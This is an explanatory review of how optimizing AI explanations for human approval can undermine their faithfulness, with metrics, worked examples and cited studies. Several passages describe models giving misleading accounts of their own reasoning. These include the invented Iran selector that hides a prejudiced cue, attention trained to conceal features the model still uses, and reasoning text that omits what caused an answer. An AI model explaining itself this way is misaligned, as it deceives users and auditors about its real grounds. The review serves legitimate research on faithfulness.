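# Optimizing explanations for human approval and what it does to their faithfulness

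## What is the difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one?

Machine-learning models compute their outputs through millions or billions of arithmetic steps, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly from those steps. The field of explainable AI tries to supply that reason. Its methods produce highlighted words, heat maps over images or short written justifications, and developers need a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The easiest way is to ask people which explanation they prefer, or which comes closest to the reasons they would have given themselves. Developers have used such judgments to train explanations and to choose explanation methods. The judgments don't establish whether the resulting explanations describe the model any better or worse.

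Suppose a judge consults a model that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The model predicts a high risk, and the explanation shown with the prediction cites three earlier convictions. This reason is relevant and easy to accept, but the defendant's postcode produced the prediction and the convictions barely affected it. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the case of a judge who trusts such an explanation, and suggests that a plausible but unfaithful one "may be the worst-case scenario". Without an explanation, the judge would know that the grounds were missing, and they would question an absurd one, but a plausible false explanation gives them no reason to check.

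Jacovi and Goldberg define *plausibility* as how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* as how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction.

American credit law already requires faithful explanations. A lender that refuses a loan must state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points to the official interpretation of this rule, which requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Congress wanted to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. If the reasons only had to be plausible, a lender could cite a thin credit history when it had actually refused the loan because of a protected characteristic.

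### One without the other

It is easy to build a system that gives plausible but unfaithful explanations. For example, a developer could collect explanations that people wrote for their own answers, then train a separate text generator to produce similar ones alongside a classifier's predictions. The generator would learn what human explanations sound like, but its training would include nothing about how the classifier works. If an explanation matched how the classifier reached its prediction, that would be a coincidence.

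Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a case in which an unfaithful explanation is useful. A system colours words in a text to show their supposed importance, but it colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon trust the maps that colour content words, which look better, and they make better decisions because the choice of what to colour hints at whether the model is right. Yet every map is wrong about what the model relied on, so better user performance is not evidence of faithfulness.

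Asking people to rate faithfulness directly does not solve this problem. To judge whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already have to understand that reasoning, and then they would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgements of an explanation's quality measure plausibility, whatever the raters are asked. People are unreliable even when explaining their own choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites research in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

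An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. A printout of every number a network computed would be a perfectly accurate account of its decision, but no judge would learn anything from it. Some of the explanations researchers use are less extreme examples.

### Kinds of explanation

**Attention weights** are numbers inside a network. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text models that compute a vector $h_t$ for each word position $t$. An attention layer scores the positions, converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_t$ that add up to one, and passes on the weighted average:

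$$h_\alpha = \sum_t \alpha_t h_t$$

A large attention weight on a word may not mean that the word mattered to the prediction. In one negative film review, the word "waste" had a large weight. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and found a very different set of weights, with the emphasis on "was", that gave the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this experiment separates the weights from the component that computes them. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not refute the first, because attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one. In addition, $h_t$ usually includes information from neighbouring words, so the weight on a position is not quite the weight on a word.

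A **saliency map** scores each word or pixel by its importance to a prediction. The scores can come from gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. They can also come from LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple, readable model to the results.

An **extracted rationale** is a piece of the input that a system selects before predicting. In a design that Tao Lei and colleagues proposed in 2016, one network picks out words and a second network predicts from those words alone. Because the second network cannot have used anything else, *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets with human rationales, treats such explanations as faithful by construction. They may not look sensible, however. On film reviews, a version that learned only from the labels "positive"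 and "negative" predicted well but scored 0.012 out of 1 for matching the passages that people had marked, though it did find some of the right words, with a word-level score of 0.322. The guarantee of faithfulness also does not cover why the first network picked those words. Jacovi and Goldberg advise testing any claim of built-in interpretability like any other claim.

Language models can also explain themselves in free text. Some systems answer first and justify the answer afterwards. With **chain of thought**, the model writes its reasoning before the answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the order in two steps, where $x$ is the question, $r$ the reasoning text and $\hat{y}$ the answer:

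$$r \sim p(r \mid x), \qquad \hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$$

The model generates its answer from both the question and its written reasoning. The reasoning can therefore be a cause of the answer, but it may still leave out whatever in the question determined that answer.

### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a human rationale, the words a person marks as the reason for a label. Call the human's words $R$ and the explainer's words $\hat{R}$. Precision is the share of the explainer's words that the human also marked, and recall is the share of the human's words that the explainer found. **Token F1** combines them:

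$$P = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R}|}, \qquad Q = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|R|}, \qquad F1 = \frac{2PQ}{P+Q}$$

Here $P$ is precision and $Q$ is recall. A looser measure works with whole passages. Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the words two passages share by the words they cover between them:

$$IoU = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R} \cup R|}$$

DeYoung and colleagues compute **IoU F1** by counting a predicted passage as a match if its IoU with some human passage exceeds 0.5, then calculating an F1 score from the matches. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a paper on hate speech detection, uses the same name for $2 \cdot IoU/(1+IoU)$, computed on each example with no threshold, which equals the token F1 of that example. Anyone comparing IoU F1 scores across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

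Both measures need a definite selection of words. For explainers that give every word a score, researchers use **AUPRC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, which shows precision and recall as the cut-off for selecting words is lowered. AUPRC is high when the words that people marked are near the top of the explainer's ranking.

### Measuring faithfulness

The standard measures for highlighted text use no human rationale. They change the input and watch the model. Let $m(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class on the full text $x$, let $x \setminus \hat{R}$ be the text without the highlighted words, and let $m(\hat{R})$ be the probability when the model receives only those words. DeYoung and colleagues define:

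$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus \hat{R})$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(\hat{R})$$

**Comprehensiveness** should be high, because deleting words that mattered should weaken the prediction. **Sufficiency** should be low, despite its name, because keeping only those words should preserve the prediction. When an explainer scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues either select as many top-scoring words as the dataset's human rationales contain on average, or average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

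An invented example shows how the two families of measures can part. A classifier receives this review and predicts "positive" with probability 0.90:

> Another Pixar sequel with a warm and moving ending.

A human annotator marks "warm and moving ending", but the classifier has learned from its training data that reviews of this studio's films tend to be favourable. Highlight A contains "Pixar", "sequel", "moving" and "ending". Removing those words lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40, and keeping only those words gives 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05.

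Highlight B is "a warm and moving". The annotator also marked three of its four words, compared with two of four for highlight A. But the probability is still 0.80 when B's words are removed, and it drops to 0.60 when only those words are kept.

| Measure | Better when | Highlight A | Highlight B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | higher | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| IoU F1 (threshold 0.5) | higher | 0 | 1.00 |
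| AUPRC | higher | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Comprehensiveness | higher | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Sufficiency | lower | 0.05 | 0.30 |

(The AUPRC figures assume that A's explainer ranks the words "Pixar", "moving", "ending", "sequel", "warm", "and", while B's ranks them "moving", "warm", "a", "and", "ending". They average the precision at each human-marked word.)

Highlight B agrees better with the annotator in every comparison but scores worse on both tests run on the model. Anyone choosing by agreement would pick B and never learn that the classifier is influenced by a studio name.

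A milder version of the same effect appears with real film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues used several methods to score the input words of a single classifier, so only the explanation differed. Attention weights agreed with human rationales better than LIME did (AUPRC 0.417 against 0.280), and LIME barely beat random scores (0.259). Yet LIME had better comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129) and marginally better sufficiency (0.093 against 0.097, where lower is better).

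LIME was more faithful than attention by both measures on all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with people on five of them. A developer who chose between the methods by agreement would have picked the less faithful one in those five cases. On the other two datasets, one of fact-checking claims and one of sentence pairs, LIME also agreed better with people. Agreement is therefore a poor guide to which method is more faithful, although the two do not always conflict. The comparison does not show what happens when someone trains an explainer to agree with people.

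### The counterfactual test for written explanations

Deleting highlighted words works only if the explanation consists of pieces of the input. A written explanation can use words that appear nowhere in it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, therefore insert words into the input until the prediction changes, and then check whether the new explanation mentions them. If $x'$ is the input $x$ with the words $W$ inserted, $f$ is the model's prediction and $e$ its explanation, the rule is:

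$$\text{if } f(x') \neq f(x) \text{ and } W \cap e(x') = \varnothing, \text{ then } e(x') \text{ is unfaithful}$$

In one example from Atanasova and colleagues, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with a symphony. The second is "A tall person in a suit", and the model correctly answers that it does neither. When the researchers add "blue" before "suit", the model switches to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation is that a man is not a tall person, which leaves out the colour that caused the switch.

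Atanasova and colleagues tested four model designs on three datasets. Some of the inserted words came from a trained editor, and others were adjectives and adverbs chosen at random. The worst design on each dataset failed on 37% to 59% of all test cases. The researchers warn against treating these figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The test covers only explanations of the changed prediction, and it finds only the failures that the editor can provoke. An inserted word might also change the prediction indirectly, by making the model rely on other words, though they presume this is rare.

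The test also gives a yes-or-no result, which can mislead when predictions seldom change. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts the test to models that take images by removing an object from a photograph. Its basic score is one minus the share of all cases in which the answer flips and the explanation omits the object. If only 5% of removals flip the answer, a model whose explanations never mention the object still scores 0.95.

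A graded version, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids this by using the whole distribution of answer probabilities. With $p_k$ and $p'_k$ the probabilities of answer $k$ before and after the change, the size of the shift is:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_k |p_k - p'_k|$$

The score is the correlation, over many examples, between this shift and whether the explanation mentions what changed. A score near zero means explanations mention influential changes no more often than changes that have little effect. An explanation could pass the original test by simply repeating the whole input, but this doesn't work in the graded version.

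### Every faithfulness measure is a proxy

None of these tests measures the model's reasoning directly. Sun notes that the decision process is not directly observable, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* that no gold-standard measure exists. A proxy can also be gamed once someone optimizes for it.

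The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways. Deleting Highlight A from the film review leaves "Another with a warm and", so some of the fall from 0.90 to 0.40 may be the classifier's response to broken English. For written explanations, Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of this sort establish only self-consistency. The tests show whether a model's answers and explanations fit together, but a model could produce a consistent pair without using the same internal computation for both.

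Good measures of faithfulness can also contradict each other. Shanklin and colleagues built a small model with four input features and proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. With scores rescaled so that the full input gets 1.00, removing features 3 and 4 lowers the score to 0.05, while removing features 2 and 3 lowers it to 0.25, so the first pair is more comprehensive. Keeping only features 3 and 4 gives 0.30, while keeping only 2 and 3 gives 0.35, so the second pair does better on sufficiency.

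Neither measure is wrong here. A highlight can mean that the prediction depends on the highlighted features or that those features are enough to support it, and the highlight alone doesn't show which. Shanklin and colleagues argue that how the explanation will be used has to determine which meaning applies. A loan applicant and an engineer looking for a fault may need different things from a list of reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg would also drop the yes-or-no question of whether a method is faithful. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information about it, so they propose asking whether a method is faithful *enough* to be useful for a particular model, task or kind of input.

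## Why would optimizing for approval make explanations less faithful?

A person who rates an explanation normally sees the explanation and the model's output, but not the computation that produced it. The judge in the reoffending case can say whether earlier convictions or a postcode would be a better basis for a prediction, but can't see which of them affected the model. The judge's ratings will favour faithful explanations only if the qualities the judge likes happen to go along with faithfulness.

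Giving people more text to read may not help. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. They took reasoning that two open models wrote for simple maths problems, deleted one sentence at a time, and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If its meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced it. Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each, picking the influential sentence from four candidates. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

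In one question, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the same figure had no effect, but deleting "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did. The model may not have needed the earlier sentence because the figure was also in the original problem, so the test is harder than it looks. The test also covers links between sentences, not the main reason for an answer. Still, these readers could see all the reasoning up to that point and were offered a cash bonus for doing well.

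### Three ways to raise approval

Suppose the model that predicts reoffending relies on the postcode, and its developer wants explanations that people will accept. The developer could retrain the model until it relies on earlier convictions. They could instead leave the model unchanged and train the explainer to mention convictions. Or they could try several existing explainers and keep the one whose output people like best.

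All three could show the judge the same explanation, but only retraining the model can make a false explanation true. A different explainer might reveal that the model already relied on convictions, but it can't make the model rely on them.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, draw nearly the same distinction. They compare an explainer to a telescope, which should show whatever is there. Training a model to use the features people use may improve the model, but it doesn't improve the explainer. Jin and colleagues treat training an explainer and choosing one as the same case, because the model stays fixed in both.

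Choosing explanation methods by plausibility is common. Jin and colleagues cite a review of papers that proposed new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 with a quantitative evaluation, 68 used plausibility, the most common of the review's twelve criteria. In a separate study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% chose an explanation method this way.

In some systems, one network produces both the prediction and the explanation. Training it for approval can change its reasoning, its explanation of that reasoning, or both, and a higher approval score is not enough to tell which changed.

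### A small model of selection

Some simple arithmetic shows what choosing by approval can do when the model stays fixed. Imagine many candidate explanations of one decision. Each has an approval score $A$ and a faithfulness score $F$, both measured in standard deviations from the average candidate. Assume that the two scores are jointly normal with correlation $r$. Faithfulness then splits into a part that moves with approval and a part that does not:

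$$F = rA + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$$

Here $Z$ is random variation that is independent of $A$ and averages zero. Selecting on approval leaves the average of $Z$ at zero, so the expected change in faithfulness is $r$ times the gain in approval. The most approved of 16 random candidates averages about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean in approval, so its expected faithfulness changes by $1.77r$.

| Candidates | Gain in approval | Faithfulness if r = 0.3 | Faithfulness if r = 0 | Faithfulness if r = −0.3 |
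|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.03 | +0.31 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 16 | +1.77 | +0.53 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 64 | +2.34 | +0.70 | 0 | −0.70 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real explainer. If $r$ is zero, optimizing for approval leaves faithfulness unchanged. It lowers faithfulness only if $r$ is negative, and showing that people can't see the computation doesn't establish that $r$ is negative.

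Even when $r$ is positive, the candidate with the highest approval can be less faithful than the average candidate. With $r = 0.3$ and 16 candidates, this happens about 29% of the time. Selecting on approval then improves faithfulness by 0.53 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for selecting on faithfulness directly.

Jin and colleagues argue from a causal diagram that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is given. Scoring plausibility requires the explanation and a person's reasons, while scoring faithfulness requires the explanation and the model. This does not make $r$ zero, because a different explanation changes both scores. Across a set of candidate explanations, the scores can rise together, or one can rise as the other falls.

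### What makes the correlation negative or positive

The correlation is likely to be negative when an honest account would admit something the judge dislikes, such as a shortcut or a stereotype. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give an invented film review as an example:

> Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short.

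In this system, a selector extracts words from a review as the rationale, and a predictor reads those words. In the training data, "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label from negative to positive. But the developer has trained the selector to match human rationales, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason for disliking a film. The selector therefore gets the best training score if it bases its choice on "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

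The predictor never receives the word "Iran", and it doesn't need to. If the selector sends it "disappointed" only when "Iran" has already led the selector to favor a negative label, "disappointed" signals that label just as well as "Iran" would. The highlight accurately shows the predictor's input, but it hides the prejudice that determined the label.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not train a model that behaves this way, but they found signs that highlights can carry hidden information. They gave a separate classifier only the positions of the highlighted words in film reviews. For one select-then-predict system, the classifier reached 69% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. As they acknowledge, this does not prove that the system's predictor used the positions.

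A faithful explanation can also lose approval just because the model's reasons are odd. In *ExSum*, Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) examined a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They expected words such as "the" and "of" to have almost no influence, but only 64% of these words fell within the narrow range they had set around zero, and some had more influence than strongly emotional words. This was partly because deleting them made sentences ungrammatical, which pushed the classifier towards "negative". No annotator would mark "the" as a reason to dislike a film, so a highlight that included it would score badly for agreement. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) makes the general point that human prior knowledge is independent of the model, so plausibility scores can penalise an accurate explanation of a strange mechanism.

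When the model reasons much as people do, the correlation is more likely to be positive. Zhou and colleagues also studied a model that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. When it answered "no", words that appeared in only one question had mostly pushed it towards that answer. Most people would accept this reason, so a faithful highlight would look sensible, unlike a random one.

The relationship between approval and faithfulness also depends on which explanations raters are choosing from. If some are gibberish, raters will reject those, and the average faithfulness of the rest may well be higher. If all of them are fluent and relevant, approval may depend more on which reasons are comfortable to hear. The same raters' approval could then correlate positively with faithfulness in the first case and negatively in the second.

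Published comparisons disagree on whether explanations that better match human judgments are also more faithful. In the film-review comparison by DeYoung and colleagues, attention weights matched human rationales better than LIME did but were less faithful. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) cites work on large language models in which scores for input words were both more faithful than the models' own written explanations and closer to human rationales. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) found no consistent relationship between human agreement and a measure based on recovering the circuits inside each network. Some models scored well on agreement and poorly on the circuit measure, while others did the reverse. That study compared different models, but a developer choosing an explanation for one model needs the correlation among the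 candidate explanations for that model, and has to measure it directly.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once someone relies on them to control an outcome. According to what is now called Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks a goal in ordinary conditions may stop doing so when someone optimizes it. Here the goal is faithfulness and the proxy is approval. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

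In the mildest case, the proxy is the goal plus random error:

$$M = G + \text{noise}$$

Selecting for a high $M$ selects partly for the goal $G$ and partly for lucky noise, so the result tends to be worse than the score suggests. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *regressional* Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable with an imperfect measure. If the noise is independent of the goal, $M$ and $G$ are always positively correlated, so selecting on $M$ is no worse than choosing at random. The correlation can be negative only if approval rewards something that conflicts with faithfulness, such as leaving out an embarrassing reason.

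*Extremal* Goodhart is more serious because strong selection reaches cases unlike those where the correlation was observed. A developer might find that raters prefer faithful explanations among twenty rough drafts, then train an explainer for months on the same kind of ratings. By the end, its outputs may look nothing like the drafts, so the early correlation would be weak evidence that raters still prefer the faithful ones.

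*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers are both longer and better, but selecting for length yields long answers that are no better. An explainer could likewise learn to add the detail typical of careful explanations without being careful. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy.

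The selection model above is too simple to capture most of this. It assumes normal distributions, so the sign of $r$ stays the same however strong the selection is. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a weak Goodhart effect when the error in a proxy is normally distributed. But if very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. A few greatly overrated explanations could then fill the top of the ranking even if approval was a fair guide for the rest. Nobody has shown that approval errors follow such a distribution, but a positive correlation in an ordinary sample does not rule it out.

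### Should anyone aim for plausibility?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers should not optimize explanations for plausibility. People give explanations for several purposes, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade, but someone who asks why a model made a decision wants to understand it, not to be persuaded of it. An explainer optimized for plausibility is optimized to persuade. The conflict is worst when the model is wrong, because a faithful explanation would help the user notice the mistake and a persuasive one would help hide it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore call the pursuit of plausibility "an ethical issue".

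The argument is strong when the model is fixed, because any gain in approval then comes from changing the explanation, and nothing in the approval score keeps the explanation accurate. The argument is weaker when a developer changes the model itself. A court has good reason to want a model that relies on convictions and ignores postcodes, and retraining the model to work that way can raise approval of its explanations without making them false.

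Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024) base their reply on this point in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*. They train a text classifier to recognise the right label both from whole texts and from the words people marked. The explainer, LIME or a similar method, has no part in the training and, in their words, "is never adjusted to convince the user". They argue that if the explanations become more plausible, it is because the classifier's reasons have become more like human ones.

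This answers the charge that the explainer has learned to persuade, but as a defense of whether the explanations are true, it depends on assumptions that may not hold. Resck and colleagues say in a footnote that their formulation assumes a perfectly faithful explainer, although they think their results show that existing ones are good enough. LIME only approximates the model it explains, so its explanations could move further toward human rationales than the classifier's reasoning does.

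The researchers also use approval when they choose the final model. Their method produces a range of classifiers that balance accuracy against plausibility differently, and they pick some by hand, partly on how well LIME's output matches human rationales. Because this selects a classifier and its explanation together, a classifier can be chosen because it reasons more like a person or because LIME's errors on it happen to resemble human rationales. The plausibility score does not distinguish between the two.

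Resck and colleagues also train only the final layer of the language models in their main experiments, though they acknowledge that removing a network's shortcuts requires updating most or all of its weights. A shortcut in the earlier layers could survive while the highlighted words improve. In their faithfulness scores, sufficiency usually improves, but comprehensiveness usually gets slightly worse.

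The Iran example is another reason to be cautious about the general claim that training the model is safe. The selector in that example is part of the model, and training it on human rationales creates the incentive to conceal. Resck's classifier has no such selector, so it doesn't have this problem. A developer can check any retrained model without relying on human approval by changing "Iran" to "Hawaii", or one postcode to another, and seeing whether the prediction still changes.

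Resck and colleagues also draw on Zhou and colleagues, who argue that explanations are easier to understand when they match what people expect. If two explanations are equally correct, the more familiar one may be preferable, which makes approval a tie-breaker to apply after establishing faithfulness. Zhou and colleagues add that a developer can sometimes correct users' expectations instead, for example by teaching them that punctuation affects a model's predictions.

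A stronger argument for plausible explanations is practical. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) reports that end users found technical explanations unintelligible even when they were correct, and never asked how the algorithm worked. On this view, a plausible explanation that people can use may be more valuable than an exact one they can't. But an expert quoted in the same paper warned that a false explanation could be more dangerous in medicine.

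Jin and colleagues offer a way to test the claim of usefulness. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a model 90%, and plausible explanations lead the doctor to accept the model's answer in 75% of cases. If plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right, and the doctor is equally accurate on the cases they keep, their combined accuracy is:

$$0.75 \times 0.90 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.875$$

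This is an average of the two accuracies, so it can never beat the better one. The doctor would do better to always follow the model. But if the explanations convinced the doctor to accept 95% of the model's right answers and only 30% of its wrong ones, the combined accuracy would be about 0.95.

Making all explanations more plausible doesn't produce that difference. Jin and colleagues compared 16 explainers on models that grade brain tumours from scans, and the explainers with higher average plausibility also gave more plausible explanations for wrong predictions. This finding concerns whether explanations mislead users, not whether they are faithful. The random coloured words in Jacovi and Goldberg's earlier example would pass the accuracy test because they look better when the model is right, even though they describe nothing in the model.

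In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) propose that people treat a language model's explanation as an argument to examine, with a person making the final decision. A doctor could check the evidence cited for a diagnosis against the patient's records without knowing how the model arrived at it. They also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. This is in tension with their proposal, because an argument can be sound however the model produced it. The tension eases if we separate two uses of explanations. The doctor wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, and can check the evidence directly. An auditor who wants to know whether the model discriminates needs to know how it reached the diagnosis, and a good argument for the diagnosis doesn't show that.

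## Does training attention on human rationales make it more faithful?

Attention weights are part of the model as well as an explanation of it, so training them to match human rationales can change both the model and the explanation. The model may learn to rely on the same words people do, or the weights may shift to those words while the prediction still depends on something else.

### The attention penalty

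Ordinary training adjusts a network to lower its classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Attention training needs texts in which people have also marked the words that justify the label, and it adds a second term to the loss. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues (2025), in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, write it in a general form:

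$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{attention}}$$

The attention term measures the gap between the model's weights and the human rationale, and $\lambda$ sets how much that gap counts. Researchers measure the gap in several ways. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, give each marked word an equal target weight $g_t$ and every other word a target of zero. They then compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

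$$L_{\text{attention}} = \sum_t g_t \log \frac{g_t}{\alpha_t}$$

Zhong and colleagues give the example "I respect my collaborator", where the model must identify the speaker's feeling towards the collaborator and the rationale is "respect". With only one word marked, the penalty is $-\log \alpha_t$ for that word. Raising the attention on "respect" from 10% to 80% would reduce the penalty from 2.30 to 0.22. They set $\lambda$ to 0.3, so the total loss would fall by about 0.62.

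The penalty doesn't depend on whether "respect" affects the answer, and training never removes the word to see if the prediction changes. The attention weights do feed into the prediction, but a recurrent network's vector for "respect" also carries information from neighbouring words. Larger networks have many attention layers, and the penalty may cover only one. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) showed that developers can train attention to hide features that a model still uses.

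### Which sentences do readers prefer?

*Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (Strout, Zhang and Mooney, 2019) compared two networks that classify film reviews as positive or negative. Each network gives every sentence a weight and predicts from the weighted sum of the sentence vectors. The three sentences with the largest weights are the explanation.

One network learned its weights from the labels alone. The other followed the design of *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2016), which uses human rationales without the joint penalty above. It first learned to estimate two probabilities for each sentence, that it is a rationale for a positive label and that it is a rationale for a negative one, and then weighted the sentence by the larger of the two.

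For each of 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly, crowdworkers saw two copies with the predicted label and chose the one whose highlighted sentences better supported that label. They preferred the supervised network's sentences in 43.5% of cases and the unsupervised network's in 20.5%, and rated the two equal in the remaining 36.1%. The unsupervised network's sentences were still reasonable, since crowdworkers preferred them to randomly chosen ones by 57.2% to 15.7%.

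In one positive review, the unsupervised network gave its largest weight to a plot sentence about the constraints of New York society, while the supervised network gave its largest weight to "the performances are absolutely breathtaking." The second sentence is clearly the better reason to call the review positive, but the first may still faithfully reflect what drove the unsupervised network's prediction. Strout and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, so their result shows only a gain in plausibility.

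Strout and colleagues also noticed that, in the reviews both networks got wrong, the supervised network tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unsupervised network more often highlighted sentences that supported the correct one. They consider this sample too small to be conclusive, and the pattern is ambiguous anyway. The supervised network might be highlighting sentences that only make its mistake look justified, or those sentences might have caused the mistake, in which case highlighting them is faithful. Deleting the sentences and running the networks again would help show which explanation is right.

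### Scoring agreement and faithfulness together

Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *HateXplain*, report both kinds of score. Annotators labelled 20,148 social media posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and marked the relevant words in the hateful and offensive ones. The researchers averaged these marks into target attention weights, and gave every word of a normal post equal weight. They trained a recurrent network and BERT, a larger network pretrained on general text, with and without the attention penalty. They set $\lambda$ to 100 because that gave the best classification performance.

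The table shows each score without attention training and then with it. To test faithfulness, Mathew and colleagues either removed the five words that the explanation ranked highest or kept only those words.

| Model | Explanation | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Attention | 0.643 → 0.841 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
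| Recurrent | LIME | 0.650 → 0.685 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT | Attention | 0.778 → 0.626 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.747 → 0.722 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

In the recurrent network, training brought attention much closer to the human rationales. But removing the five words with the most attention lowered the predicted probability by almost the same amount as before, and keeping only those words preserved it slightly less well. Training therefore made the explanation much more plausible but no more faithful by either test.

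The LIME scores help explain why, because LIME doesn't use attention weights. If the network had come to depend on the marked words as much as its attention weights suggest, LIME should have detected a similar change. But LIME's AUPRC rose by 0.035, about a sixth of the rise for attention. The training probably changed the network's reasoning a little and its attention weights much more. The ratio is only a rough guide, since LIME could have missed part of the change.

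BERT was an exception. Training its attention to match human rationales made it agree with them less, and sufficiency became considerably worse. Mathew and colleagues don't explain why. This is the clearest loss of faithfulness in the table, but agreement also fell, so the result can't show that higher approval makes explanations less faithful. The LIME explanations of the same network became more comprehensive, so attention training may have changed what BERT relied on even though its attention did not reflect the change.

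Small differences in these scores are hard to interpret because each row compares two separately trained networks, which may react differently to a text with words missing. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* found that the sufficiency of human rationales was positive on average across six datasets for BERT but negative for ModernBERT, a newer network. The paper concludes that sufficiency reflects the effect of the surrounding context more than how informative the marked words are. A change of 0.04 could therefore reflect how a network handles fragments as much as how faithful its explanation is.

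Mathew and colleagues also varied $\lambda$. They report that a larger value improved agreement and sufficiency but made comprehensiveness worse.

### Supervising one attention head

BERT has twelve layers with twelve attention heads each. A head is a separate set of attention weights, so the network has 144 of them. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, supervise just one by default, in a method they call Supervised Rational Attention. BERT places a special marker at the start of each text and classifies the text from the marker's final vector. The penalty applies to the weights that one head assigns to the words when it updates that marker:

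$$L_{\text{attention}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t (\alpha_t - r_t)^2$$

Here $n$ is the length of the text, and $r_t$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty applies only to offensive and hateful posts.

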